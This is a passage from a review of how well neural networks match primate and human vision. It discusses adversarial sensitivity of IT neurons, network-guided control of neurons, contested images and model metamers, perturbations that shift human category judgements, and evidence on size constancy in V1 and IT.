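Even with a lower bound, it is unclear which network units are the right ones to compare. The team used the last layer before the output because it plays a similar role to IT, although an earlier layer had matched IT best in their search. Units in that earlier layer could be more or less sensitive. Because the data come from 21 sites in one monkey and the difference is so small, it seems safer to say that robust units and IT sites are about equally sensitive than to rank them.

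### Single sites, populations and perception

Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox because primate vision seems robust but IT neurons are easy to perturb. They suggest that perception may be less robust than people think, or that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in an area that receives their signals.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. They argue that there would be a paradox only if a few IT neurons carried the information about an object's category, so that changing one neuron changed the category. If the monkey still saw a dog, as they assume, the category must depend on the joint activity of many neurons. They add that a system can be robust when its individual neurons are not, and vice versa.

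They are right, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a later brain area averages 100 sites, each of which responds one standard deviation more strongly to cups than to shoes. The midpoint between the two categories is then half a standard deviation from each. An attack that moves one site by three standard deviations moves the average by only 0.03 standard deviations, which leaves it on the cup side of the midpoint. But an attack that lowers all 100 sites by slightly more than half a standard deviation pushes the average past the midpoint, even though no site has moved far.

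The comment's account of what Guo and colleagues assumed is less fair. They write that the field no longer regards IT neurons as pure category detectors, and the population-level correction they propose is close to the comment's own explanation. Also, no one checked whether the monkey still saw a dog, because the monkey's only task was to keep its gaze still.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also claim that the results imply nothing about the robustness of primate vision as a whole. The results don't prove anything about it, but they are probably weak evidence. Among the networks in the same study, the one whose units' responses changed most is also the easiest to fool with attacks. The sensitivity of single sites therefore makes it somewhat less likely that primate vision is exceptionally robust, though it doesn't show how an attack would affect a decision based on thousands of neurons. Experimenters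 could test that more directly by using the same loop to attack a weighted sum of many sites that separates two categories.

In their comment, Lonnqvist and colleagues also ask for larger recordings and more behavioural tests, which bears on how networks are scored more generally. If IT spreads information across a large population of neurons, recordings from a few sites may miss much of that information, and a network could match those sites without sharing the population code.

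### Whether copying IT would make a network robust

The measurements by Guo and colleagues support a narrower conclusion than their abstract, which suggests that the belief behind brain-inspired defences "might not be well founded". The units of an ordinary ResNet50 would become far less sensitive, perhaps by a factor of ten, if they responded exactly as IT sites do. This is compatible with the finding by Dapello, Kar and colleagues that networks trained to match IT became more robust. But the units of an adversarially trained network would gain no robustness from the same change and might become slightly more sensitive.

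Copying IT responses could also miss whatever protects perception from tiny image changes. A network trained to match average responses to ordinary photographs learns little about how the neurons react to tiny changes in those photographs. If the protection comes from the way later areas combine IT neurons, a network would have to copy that combination as well as the responses of individual sites. Experiments on perception would have to establish whether people withstand changes of this size.

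### Steering several sites at once

Changing the response of one site is weaker evidence than changing a pattern across several. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to shift the activity of groups of IT sites in a chosen direction without changing anything else. They also used a ResNet50 adversarially trained with a budget of 2. On the first day, they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted the network to the recorded sites, typically ten, and altered a new set of photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkey both the original and altered versions. The main results come from six such experiments in three monkeys.

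Let $\Delta$ be the change in the responses of $n$ sites when the altered photograph replaces the original, and $\hat u$ the intended direction, a vector of length 1. Gaziv and colleagues separate the intended effect from the side effects:

$$\text{on target}=\Delta\cdot\hat u\qquad \text{off target}=\frac{\|\Delta-(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u\|}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

For example, the goal might be to raise the response of one site out of ten. If that site's response rises by 3 units and the other nine rise by 1 unit each, the on-target value is 3 and the off-target value is 1. One unit is the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural photographs, so four units cover most of the site's usual range.

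In one experiment with seven sites, the team raised the responses of three sites in turn by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 units, with little effect on the others. Unaltered photographs drove the first site at 54 to 294 spikes per second, and the altered ones drove it at 514 on average. For arbitrary combinations of sites, the typical on-target change was 2.7 units, about two and a half times the off-target change. The side effects differed between photographs, so the ratio rose to nearly five when the team first averaged the responses over photographs. The method worked about as well on rapid sequences of crops from smartphone pictures, which imitate how eyes move around a scene.

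According to the model, no single pattern added to every photograph would work, so each photograph needed its own. The model was fairly good at predicting which combinations of sites would be easy to shift, but it overestimated the size and precision of the shifts. The network may be a poor model of IT, but errors in the fitting alone can also cause a large shortfall. The team showed this in a simulation by replacing the monkey with units from the same network and fitting the model to those. The ratio of intended effect to side effects was still five times lower than predicted, even with as many photographs as ImageNet contains.

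The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers. Their method limits the side effects but not the size of the image change, so the results don't correspond to a particular perturbation budget. The results suggest that many different states of IT may go with the same percept, which would help explain how neurons' responses can change so easily while perception stays the same. But the researchers did not test what the monkeys saw, and ten sites are a tiny sample of IT's roughly 10 million neurons.

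### Equal prediction, unequal control

Both of these IT studies relied on robust networks. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* by comparing a robust ResNet50 with an ordinary one. They recorded from face patches in two macaques and fitted both networks to the neurons' responses to 800 photographs. The networks predicted responses to other photographs about equally well.

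The team then took ten photographs and used each network to make 11 versions of every one, with predicted responses rising in equal steps from well below the original's to well above it. If the network has the right features, the neuron's firing should climb the same steps. For the five most reliable sites in each monkey, these were the average correlations between intended and measured responses:

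| Network behind the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Robust ResNet50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

One possible reason is that the robust network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the ordinary one changed textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses.

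The advantage isn't limited to one network design or to face patches. Binxu Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports recordings from V3, V4 and anterior IT in five macaques, using networks chosen from a set of ten. Most of the networks other than AlexNet predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well, but only adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently controlled the neurons. So far, the published details come mainly from short conference papers and abstracts, and the tests favour the sites with the most reliable responses.

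### Why good predictors can fail at control

A network that depends on fur can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to an animal's outline, as long as fur and outline occur together in the photographs. But an image designed with that network to change the neuron's activity gets more fur and keeps the same outline, so the activity hardly changes.

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain this with a linear model. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature $c$, so $y=c$, but a regression on noisy data gives

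$$\hat y=c+2f$$

where $f$ is an unrelated fine-detail feature. In natural photographs $f$ varies little, say with one hundredth of the variance of $c$. The mistake then hardly matters for prediction, and $\hat y$ still explains 96% of the variance in $y$. To raise $\hat y$ as efficiently as possible, however, an attack changes the features in proportion to their weights. Raising $c$ by 1 and $f$ by 2 raises the prediction by 5 and the neuron's response by only 1. Most of the effort goes into fine detail that the neuron ignores.

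The regression makes such mistakes because $f$ barely varies across the photographs, so they provide little information about its weight. A penalty on large weights reduces these errors, and how much error remains depends on the number of photographs and features and on the neuron's noise. The theory fits the group's wider comparison of networks, in which those that failed at control tended to produce fine patterns with little effect on the neurons. But it is a simplification, because real networks are not linear and the difference between ordinary and robust ones arises before the regression.

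Some of the networks that failed to produce effective images could still predict which of the other networks' images would work. A network that gives poor control may therefore still have the features a neuron responds to, along with others that dominate when an attack follows its gradients. Testing each network on images made with other networks, as well as on its own, helps show which features it contains.

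Sensitivity alone is a less reliable guide. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked models fitted to human fMRI responses, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 that pilot tests suggested people could not detect. The models' predictions shifted drastically, and the size of the shift differed between models that predicted brain responses equally well. They reason that a good model's predictions should stay stable when people notice no change. But the IT sites studied by Guo and colleagues responded to changes that people could barely detect, so a perfectly stable model of those sites would be wrong. An fMRI voxel averages over many neurons and may well be more stable, but only new recordings could establish that. Control experiments avoid assuming that responses should be stable, because they test whether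 neurons change as the model predicts, whatever the size of the change.

### From neurons to what the animal sees

Controlling neurons doesn't show what role they play in perception. When an image designed with a network makes a face-patch site fire more, something in the image affects the site, but the experiment doesn't show whether the site tracks the shape of an object in the world or only a curve in the picture. It also doesn't show whether the animal would notice a difference.

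*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes networks whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, so that researchers can predict how an electric current will spread and choose where to apply it. In two macaques performing a visual recognition task, stimulation guided by these models significantly changed what the animals reported. Model-guided stimulation of high-level visual cortex can therefore change perception, or at least the decisions based on it. But an electric current bypasses the eye and affects many neighbouring neurons at once, whereas a faint change to a photograph has to pass through the whole ventral stream first. Gaziv and colleagues leave the effect of such image changes on perceptual reports to future experiments.

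## Comparing networks with human judgements on contested images

Recordings from monkeys do not establish what the animals see, but researchers can ask people what they see and compare their answers with a network's. Ordinary photographs are a poor test because most networks and people agree about them. Some researchers therefore build images for which two networks give different answers, or images that produce the same activity in a network as a photograph but may look quite different to people. Even very robust networks often disagree with people about such images. But image changes designed with a robust network can also shift people's judgements, so people and the network must be sensitive to some of the same things.

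### Why ordinary photographs settle little

A network might tell pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, this network's answers would match people's, although it ignores the animals. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) use this example in *Controversial stimuli* to show that the more accurate of two networks need not be the more humanlike.

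Photographs also do little to distinguish networks. Meding found in *Trivial or impossible* (2021) that all the networks tested classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly and another 11.5% incorrectly. Only the remaining 42.5% can show differences in which photographs the networks get right.

Avitan and Golan, whose simulations often failed to identify the right network from human-like judgements, recommended pictures on which the candidates make different predictions. Golan and colleagues had already developed a way to make them, which they call controversial stimuli. For networks $A$ and $B$ and categories $a$ and $b$, they score an image $x$ by

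$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a|x),\;1-p_A(b|x),\;p_B(b|x),\;1-p_B(a|x)\,\}$$

where $p_A(a|x)$ is the probability that $A$ gives to the image containing $a$. Suppose one network gives "cup" 0.95 and "bowl" 0.10, while the other gives "bowl" 0.90 and "cup" 0.20. The four values are then 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, so the score is 0.80. The procedure starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. The team kept images that reached at least 0.75.

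When two networks classify the same image differently, at least one must be wrong about what people see. Both are wrong if people see neither category, which may happen. An adversarial test needs a small perturbation budget because it has to assume that the alteration leaves the correct answer unchanged. Contested images don't need this limit because people judge the finished image.

This happened regularly when Golan and colleagues generated images to make ordinary networks disagree, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 60 people rated how likely each category was to be present in contested and ordinary pictures. JEM-20, a network that learns what the training pictures look like as well as how to label them, predicted their ratings best, followed by two adversarially trained networks. None of the seven networks reached the noise ceiling. On the ordinary pictures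 alone, the best predictor was a VGG-16 with neither kind of special training.

In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte takes these experiments as evidence that human vision also relies on an internal model of how things look. The CIFAR-10 results support this only weakly, because JEM-20 was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks on the contested images.

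### Four robust networks and 1,008 images

When both networks are robust, this method often produces images that people can't recognize. Such an image shows that the networks are overconfident, but it reveals little about where they draw the line between, say, a lion and a dog. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore searched only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. The search varied BigGAN's inputs and favoured pictures for which two classifiers gave confident, conflicting answers. The results don't all look natural, but they contain object-like forms.

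The team used two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, all adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to four grey levels. They still label 42% to 62% of ImageNet photographs correctly when AutoAttack makes changes within that limit. VOneResNet50 fails almost completely against changes of that size.

The four classifiers form six pairs. With eight categories, such as lion, golden retriever and race car, there are 56 ways to assign a different category to each network in a pair. Three images for every combination of pair and categories make 1,008 images. Each of 60 people judged 168 of them, choosing between the two networks' answers and reporting whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

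| Whose answers | Images | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| The four classifiers | Built against the classifier in question | 48.6–51.3% |
| The four classifiers | Built against two of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Other individual people | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

People's choices on the images built against each classifier were far from random. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

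### What choosing images for disagreement fixes in advance

The agreement rates in the first row had to average close to 50%, so that average is not evidence that the classifiers failed to learn human categories. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, and the person has to pick one of those answers. Every choice therefore agrees with exactly one classifier, so the pair's agreement rates add up to 100%. The four published figures do average 50.0%.

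The same would happen with two doctors who are each right in 99 cases out of 100. If someone collects only the cases in which they disagree and one of them is right, their accuracy will average 50%. We can't tell from that figure how often either doctor is wrong in ordinary practice.

The experiment could have shown a clear winner among the four classifiers. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier, with realistic variation between individuals, and that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices, even on images built against it. In the real data, a classifier's share of the choices within a pair ranged from 42.1% to 57.9%, and no pair differed significantly from an even split.

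The same arithmetic would put the classifiers' average agreement with people near half for the clearest images too. The classifiers matched people 45.3% to 54.5% of the time when all ten agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when people marked their choices as certain. These subsets do show that, for some images, all ten people chose the same category while a highly robust network scored the other higher, often much higher.

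Another score also accounts for confidence and isn't tied to a fixed average. It runs from −1 to 1 and was weakly but significantly positive for the two convolutional networks, at 0.10 and 0.15. Their preferences therefore carried a little information about human judgements that the simple agreement rates don't capture.

### Networks that took no part in making the images

The 17 further networks provide stronger evidence of a gap between robust networks and people. Reznik and colleagues didn't use them to make or select any image, so all 17 could have agreed with people every time. Instead, the networks agreed with an individual 14 percentage points less often than another person did. They agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single alternative way of dividing up the categories.

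Other networks agree with people in about two thirds of the judgements, which suggests that many mistakes are specific to the network the images target. A test that used only images targeting other networks would miss those mistakes.

The comparison somewhat favours people. The images came from a search for weaknesses in robust ImageNet classifiers. The 17 networks are also robust ImageNet classifiers, some with related designs, so they may share some of these weaknesses. Nobody can build images to target a particular person's visual system. The 14-point gap therefore applies to these images, and the gap is probably smaller for ordinary photographs.

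Among the 17 networks, closer agreement with people was not associated with greater robustness, size or accuracy on unaltered photographs. With so few networks, a moderate relationship could go undetected. Still, all 17 are robust by the usual standard and fell short of human agreement, which is enough to support the paper's title.

Another limitation is that people could not answer "neither". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* had reported that people can anticipate the labels machines give to strange images. According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, such agreement depends heavily on which images and answers the experimenters offer, and people may guess from superficial features such as colour. Some of the agreement between people in the new experiment could likewise come from shared guesses about ambiguous shapes.

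### Images that a network cannot tell from a photograph

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for images that look different to people but not to the network, the reverse of adversarial examples. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in one stage of a network as a given photograph, but can otherwise differ from it. If the network discards only what people also ignore when they recognize objects, a metamer of a cup should still look like a cup to people.

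To make one, the team started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A-A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where $A$ is the stage's activity for the photograph and $A'$ its activity for the new image. In these networks each stage depends only on the one before, so later stages match as well, including the final answer. The team kept a metamer only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of pictures and the network gave it the photograph's label.

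People saw 400 photographs and their metamers for 300 milliseconds each and sorted them into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages were easy to recognize because they closely resembled the photographs. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance at the last stages, where many metamers look like noise. Two of the first five networks tested held the top two places at the time in a Brain-Score ranking of neural prediction. Late-stage metamers were still hard to recognize when networks were trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture.

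Adversarial training made metamers from the deeper stages much more recognizable, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognizability of final-stage metamers was 0.31 and not significant. Something about the training seems to matter more than the degree of robustness it achieves.

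VOneAlexNet, which includes a simulated V1, was about as robust to small changes as LowpassAlexNet, a network that smooths its feature maps before reducing their resolution. Yet people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often. This comparison also shows that equally robust networks can lose very different information in their internal processing.

### Metamers and neural scores

Feather and colleagues also compared 26 networks' Brain-Score results for V1, V2, V4 and IT with how recognizable the networks' metamers were to people. For each area they used the network stage that best predicted the neurons' responses. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none of the four was significant after correction for multiple tests. The neural scores differed little between networks, which makes a relation harder to find. But measurement noise would have allowed a correlation of up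 to 0.92 for IT, so noise alone doesn't explain the weak result.

Metamers reveal differences between images that a network has discarded and that a regression score does not measure. They are also a strict test, because visual cortex may not discard much of this information. Feather and colleagues suggest that it may keep an object's identity and its pose on separate axes, so that a readout can ignore pose without the system losing it. Passing the metamer test is not by itself evidence of humanlike recognition, because a network that copied the image would pass without recognizing anything.

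Most of the lost information seems to differ from network to network. Other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers, and their success correlated closely with people's. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late-stage metamers can become recognizable when the procedure matches several convolutional networks at once. On the contested images, many errors were likewise specific to a single network.

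### Changes that shift people's judgements

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used a robust network to change what people reported seeing. They altered photographs from nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab, showed each for 200 milliseconds and asked which category it belonged to. Two years later, Gaziv and colleagues used the same kind of network to steer groups of IT sites in monkeys.

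Image changes designed to disrupt recognition stopped people from naming the original category in about 90% of reports at an $\ell_2$ budget of 30. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against a chance level of about 11%. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary ResNet50 had almost no effect on people. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, within the same budget, didn't work either. The disruption was similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on very brief viewing.

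Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because random changes of that size don't disturb human recognition, and because two natural photographs typically lie about 130 apart. But they also note that most adversarial studies use budgets of 3 or less. Spread evenly over a picture, a budget of 30 changes each colour value by about 20 grey levels, which people can see. If the altered dog now has visible features of a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable answer. The experiment therefore shows that a robust network can find efficient changes to features that people use, but not that people share networks' weakness to imperceptible changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) does report that subtle changes have some influence on people.

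The match was incomplete. People typically needed about twice as large a change as a robust network did for the same amount of disruption.

### Shared sensitivity and different boundaries

An invented example shows how a network can influence people's judgements and still disagree with them about categories. Let $s$ measure how cup-like an object's shape is and $t$ how cup-like its surface is. People answer "cup" when $s>0$ and otherwise "bowl". A robust network answers "cup" when $s+t>0$, and an ordinary one when $s+10t>0$. If $s$ and $t$ have the same sign in photographs, people and both networks give the same answers for them.

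For a bowl with $s=-1$ and $t=0$, an efficient attack again changes the features in proportion to their weights. The robust network switches to "cup" after a change of size 0.71, and people switch at twice that size, 1.41, if the change continues in the same direction. With an attack on the ordinary network, the network switches at 0.1 but people switch only at about 10. Changes designed with the robust network therefore work on people, while those designed with the ordinary network hardly do.

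The robust network's boundary between cups and bowls still differs from people's. People classify an object with $s=-1$ and $t=2$ as a bowl, but the network classifies it as a cup. A search for disagreements between people and the network can find such objects even if they never occur in photographs. If a stage of the network carries only the sum $s+t$, the bowl in this example is also a metamer, at that stage, of a cup with $s=1$ and $t=0$.

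Adversarial training does little to prevent this, because it only requires stable answers within a small distance of the training photographs. Reznik and colleagues attribute their results to this limit, since their search could go well beyond it. Gaziv and colleagues started from a particular picture and followed a direction that the network and people partly share.

The two experiments also used differently trained networks. The networks that influenced people most had been trained to withstand $\ell_2$ changes, whereas all those in the 2026 comparison had been trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ changes. Gaziv and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$ training gave significantly weaker control over people's judgements, so the difference in training may explain some of the disagreement on contested images. Repeating the 2026 comparison with $\ell_2$-trained networks could test this.

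## Whether V1 and IT neurons track image features or objects

A network that predicts IT perfectly would carry information about distal objects only if IT does. The evidence from recordings is mixed, even though primates rely on the ventral stream to recognize objects. V1 neurons respond to local image features, with some adjustment for the surrounding scene. Many IT neurons tolerate changes in an object's image, and in one part of IT most neurons follow a face's physical size more closely than its image size. But other experiments suggest that high-level visual cortex represents objects largely by texture.

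### Tolerance and constancy

A neuron is tolerant if its response changes little when an object's image changes. It shows constancy if its response follows a property of the object, such as its height, while the image changes. Here are three invented neurons responding to cups, in spikes per second:

| Cup | Height of image | Follows image size | Tolerant | Size constancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm tall, 0.5 m away | 11° | 30 | 20 | 10 |
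| 10 cm tall, 2 m away | 3° | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 cm tall, 2 m away | 11° | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Moving the ordinary cup back shows which neuron follows image size, but the other two don't change their firing rates, so only the giant cup can distinguish them. Its image is as tall as the near cup's, so a neuron can respond differently to the two cups only by using information about distance. For small angles, image size is roughly physical size divided by distance ($\theta\approx S/D$), so a neuron that follows $S$ has to, in effect, multiply image size by distance.

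Reports of tolerance in IT often mean only that a neuron keeps the same ranking of objects. *Encoding of 3D physical dimensions by face-selective cortical neurons* (Khandhadia, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) points out that this ranking often survives a change of scale even though the neuron's firing rate changes a great deal. Researchers have seldom asked what those changes in firing rate track.

### Small patches in V1

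According to *Reunification of Object and View-Center Background Information*, a V1 receptive field near the centre of gaze is 0.5 to 2 degrees wide, so it covers only a small part of the near cup. The edge that makes the neuron fire could belong to the cup's rim, a shadow or a table.

V1 as a whole doesn't favour objects either. In *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017) used fMRI while people viewed intact and scrambled pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. Scrambling preserved the pictures' low-level properties but removed the combinations of features that make up an object. V1, V2 and V3 all responded more strongly to the scrambled pictures, though the difference was smaller in V3. Higher areas of the ventral stream respond more strongly to intact pictures.

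### Perceived size in V1

Experiments with pictures of corridors show that two images of the same size can activate different-sized parts of V1, which would not happen if V1 simply mapped the retinal image. When two identical objects are pasted into the picture, one at the near end of the corridor and one at the far end, the far one seems to take up more of the picture. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* reports that the perceived difference is around 20%, and that Scott Murray and colleagues found in 2006 that activity in human V1 also varied by about 20% as people looked from the near object to the far one.

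In *Object-centered shifts of receptive field positions in monkey primary visual cortex*, Ni, Murray and Horwitz (2014) recorded from single V1 neurons while monkeys viewed rings at the front or back of a pictured corridor. The neurons' receptive fields shifted towards the ring's centre when it was at the back and outwards when it was at the front.

An example with invented numbers shows why an inward shift could make the ring look larger. Suppose a ring has a radius of 2 degrees, and a neuron's receptive field normally lies 2.2 degrees from the ring's centre, so the ring misses it. If the receptive field moves inwards by 0.2 degrees, the ring activates a neuron that normally responds to a ring 10% larger. Later areas that treat V1 as a fixed map would register the larger ring. *Size Constancy Mechanisms*, a paper on touch that reviews this work, reports that Ni and colleagues did not think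 attention or simple features of the picture could explain the shifts.

These effects are much too small to be size constancy in V1, though they are sometimes described that way. If the far end of the corridor is four times as far away as the near end, a real object there would have to be four times as large to cast the same image, but the change in V1 is only 20%. V1 seems to follow perceived angular size, or how much of the view an object appears to take up. Because the corridor is a picture and the two rings are the same size on the screen, V1 activity departs from their actual size as well as from the retinal image. This is apparently because processing that helps in real scenes also affects flat pictures.

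The adjustment probably starts outside V1. Interpreting a corridor requires information from a large part of the scene, and *Behavioral examination of the role of the primary visual cortex* (2023) describes feedback from higher areas as a likely source. In its experiments, a second image quickly followed the first, a technique meant to interrupt feedback. People still saw the corridor illusion as long as they had seen the corridor beforehand, which could mean that feedback about the scene can arrive before the object appears. Song, Schwarzkopf and Rees (2011), in *Interocular induction of illusory size perception*, found that the related Ponzo illusion was equally strong when one eye saw the object and the other saw its surroundings. The scene must therefore affect perceived size after signals from the two eyes are combined. That is consistent with feedback, but some V1 neurons also combine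 signals from both eyes, so it doesn't rule out processing within V1.

V1 activity doesn't always match perception. Ho and Schwarzkopf (2022), in *The human primary visual cortex (V1) encodes the perceived position*, found that human V1 activity matches the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. They found no match for the curveball illusion, in which a moving object seems to follow a different path from its real one.

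The usual V1 benchmark can't test for these effects because it uses textures and noise, which don't show a scene with depth. The VOneBlock can't reproduce them because its filters stay in the same place whatever surrounds an object. A network could therefore match V1 perfectly on the benchmark and still lack the part of V1's behaviour that depends on interpreting a scene.

### Tolerance in IT and its limits

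Tolerance is useful only together with selectivity, because a neuron that responds equally to everything is perfectly tolerant but cannot distinguish objects. Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance (“Invariance”) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, found that both increase from V4 to IT, as we would expect if the ventral stream were separating objects from their position, size and background.

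The tolerance of IT neurons is far from complete, though. DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) trained monkeys to identify shapes only 0.6 degrees wide and moved the shapes by up to 1.5 degrees from the centre of gaze. The monkeys stayed about as fast and accurate, but the 146 neurons recorded at the front of IT were far more sensitive to position than reported receptive field sizes had suggested. Behaviour can therefore be more tolerant than single neurons, presumably because it depends on many neurons together. IT sites also respond to adversarial changes that people can hardly see, so a site can tolerate ordinary changes and still respond to a small targeted one.

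Ratan Murty and Arun (2015) found, in *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, that IT neurons first responded differently to different views of an object and only later signalled the object's identity across views. The neurons also showed this tolerance to viewpoint for silhouettes, so Ratan Murty and Arun suggest that similar outlines could be enough to produce it. The delay therefore need not mean that IT gradually works out an object's three-dimensional shape. If a cup's outline changes little as the cup turns, a neuron can respond similarly to two views without representing the cup's depth.

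### Position, size and pose

In 2016, members of the team that made the standard V4 and IT recordings reported that the IT population is tolerant but still carries information about more than an object's identity. They used 5,760 pictures of the same kind as in those recordings and fitted linear readouts to each area's activity to measure how well they could recover an object's position, size and pose.

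IT gave better estimates than V4 of every property measured, including position, which researchers had usually associated with earlier areas. IT also better predicted which judgements people find difficult. The comparison with V1 used a V1 model rather than recordings. Earlier areas contain information about the position of every edge, but on a cluttered background a weighted sum of local edges doesn't reveal which ones belong to the object.

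The result is strong evidence that IT retains more than object category, but it is not evidence of size constancy. "Size" here means the object's diameter in degrees of visual angle, which is a proximal feature. A neuron population that tracked image size perfectly would do very well on this test but fail the comparison between the near cup and the giant cup. Pose is closer to a distal property because it describes how a three-dimensional object is turned relative to the viewer, but a readout fitted to a limited set of objects might estimate pose from features of their outlines alone.

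The same analysis included a network trained only to categorize photographs. Its last hidden layer gave more accurate estimates of every property than its earlier layers did, just as IT gave the most accurate estimates among the brain areas. Training on categories alone can therefore produce this pattern, so a network that shows it may not have learned anything about physical size.

Experience also changes how much information IT carries. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) compared IT recordings from monkeys with and without object training. Vertical position was 20.5% easier to read out after training, although the confidence interval for the difference was wide. Information about size and eccentricity also increased.

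IT, at the end of the ventral stream, evidently still carries some information about features of the image itself, alongside information about what the object is. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure* (2013), IT responses reflected overall brightness, area and aspect ratio as well as shape. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) reports that orientation, which V1 represents very precisely, is represented again in IT.

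### Physical size in a face patch

Khandhadia and colleagues ran almost the same test as the giant cup, but with faces. They recorded from the anterior fundus (AF) face patch, a face-selective part of IT, in two macaques. A 3D television showed a realistic computer model of a macaque's head for 500 milliseconds at a time. Each eye received its own image, so the head appeared at a definite distance. The head had nine sizes, from 8.7 to 17.3 cm, and nine distances, from 63.3 to 126.7 cm. Nine of the 81 combinations had the same image size, 7.8 degrees. Among these nine, the largest head was twice as large and twice as far away as the smallest.

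Of the 87 neurons in this experiment, 56 responded differently to the nine heads with equal image size. This alone doesn't prove that they followed size, because the larger heads were also further away, and a neuron that followed only distance would have responded differently too. The team therefore used all 81 combinations to compare regressions. Their measure can be written as

$$\text{preference}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{size}}-\Delta_{\text{angle}}}{\Delta_{\text{both}}}\times 100\%$$

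where each $\Delta$ is the improvement in fit when the regression uses physical size, image size (the retinal angle) or both. If physical size alone gives 70% of the joint improvement and image size alone gives 30%, the preference is +40%. The actual median was +37.8%. Physical size explained the responses better than image size in 65 neurons, and in a separate comparison it explained them better than distance, also in 65.

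This is the best evidence here that IT neurons track a property of the object rather than its image. The result differs greatly from that of an early experiment, published in 1986, in which only four cells kept their preference for a face's absolute size when its distance changed. The difference may be due to the unambiguous depth given to the heads, the choice of recording site, or both.

Most of the neurons fired most strongly to the largest or smallest heads, and only five preferred the normal size of 13 cm. Khandhadia and colleagues suggest that the neurons may respond to deviations from an expected size. To explore this, they recorded from another 69 neurons while showing heads from 1.3 to 26 cm wide, and 51 responded most to sizes at the extremes. All these heads appeared at the same distance, so image size and physical size changed together, and this second experiment can't distinguish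 a preference for extreme physical sizes from one for extreme image sizes.

A third experiment used other objects, from fruit to a house, all rendered at the same range of sizes and again at one distance. Whether neurons preferred small or large faces, they tended to prefer large versions of the other object that drove them best. A given firing rate therefore doesn't indicate the same size for every object. It also isn't known whether these neurons would track physical size if perspective, rather than the difference between the two eyes' images, indicated the distance. If they did, the case for size constancy would be much stronger, because the neurons would be tracking physical size with different distance cues.

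### Three-dimensional shape

IT neurons' shape preferences also depend partly on three-dimensional shape, not only on the flat image. *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation* describes a 2008 study by Yamane and colleagues in which neurons kept their preferences for three-dimensional shapes when the shading changed, but became less selective when depth cues were removed. Shading patterns alone are therefore unlikely to explain these preferences. But the same review describes other neurons that responded consistently to flat caricatures of solid shapes, and concludes that IT probably codes both flat and three-dimensional shape.

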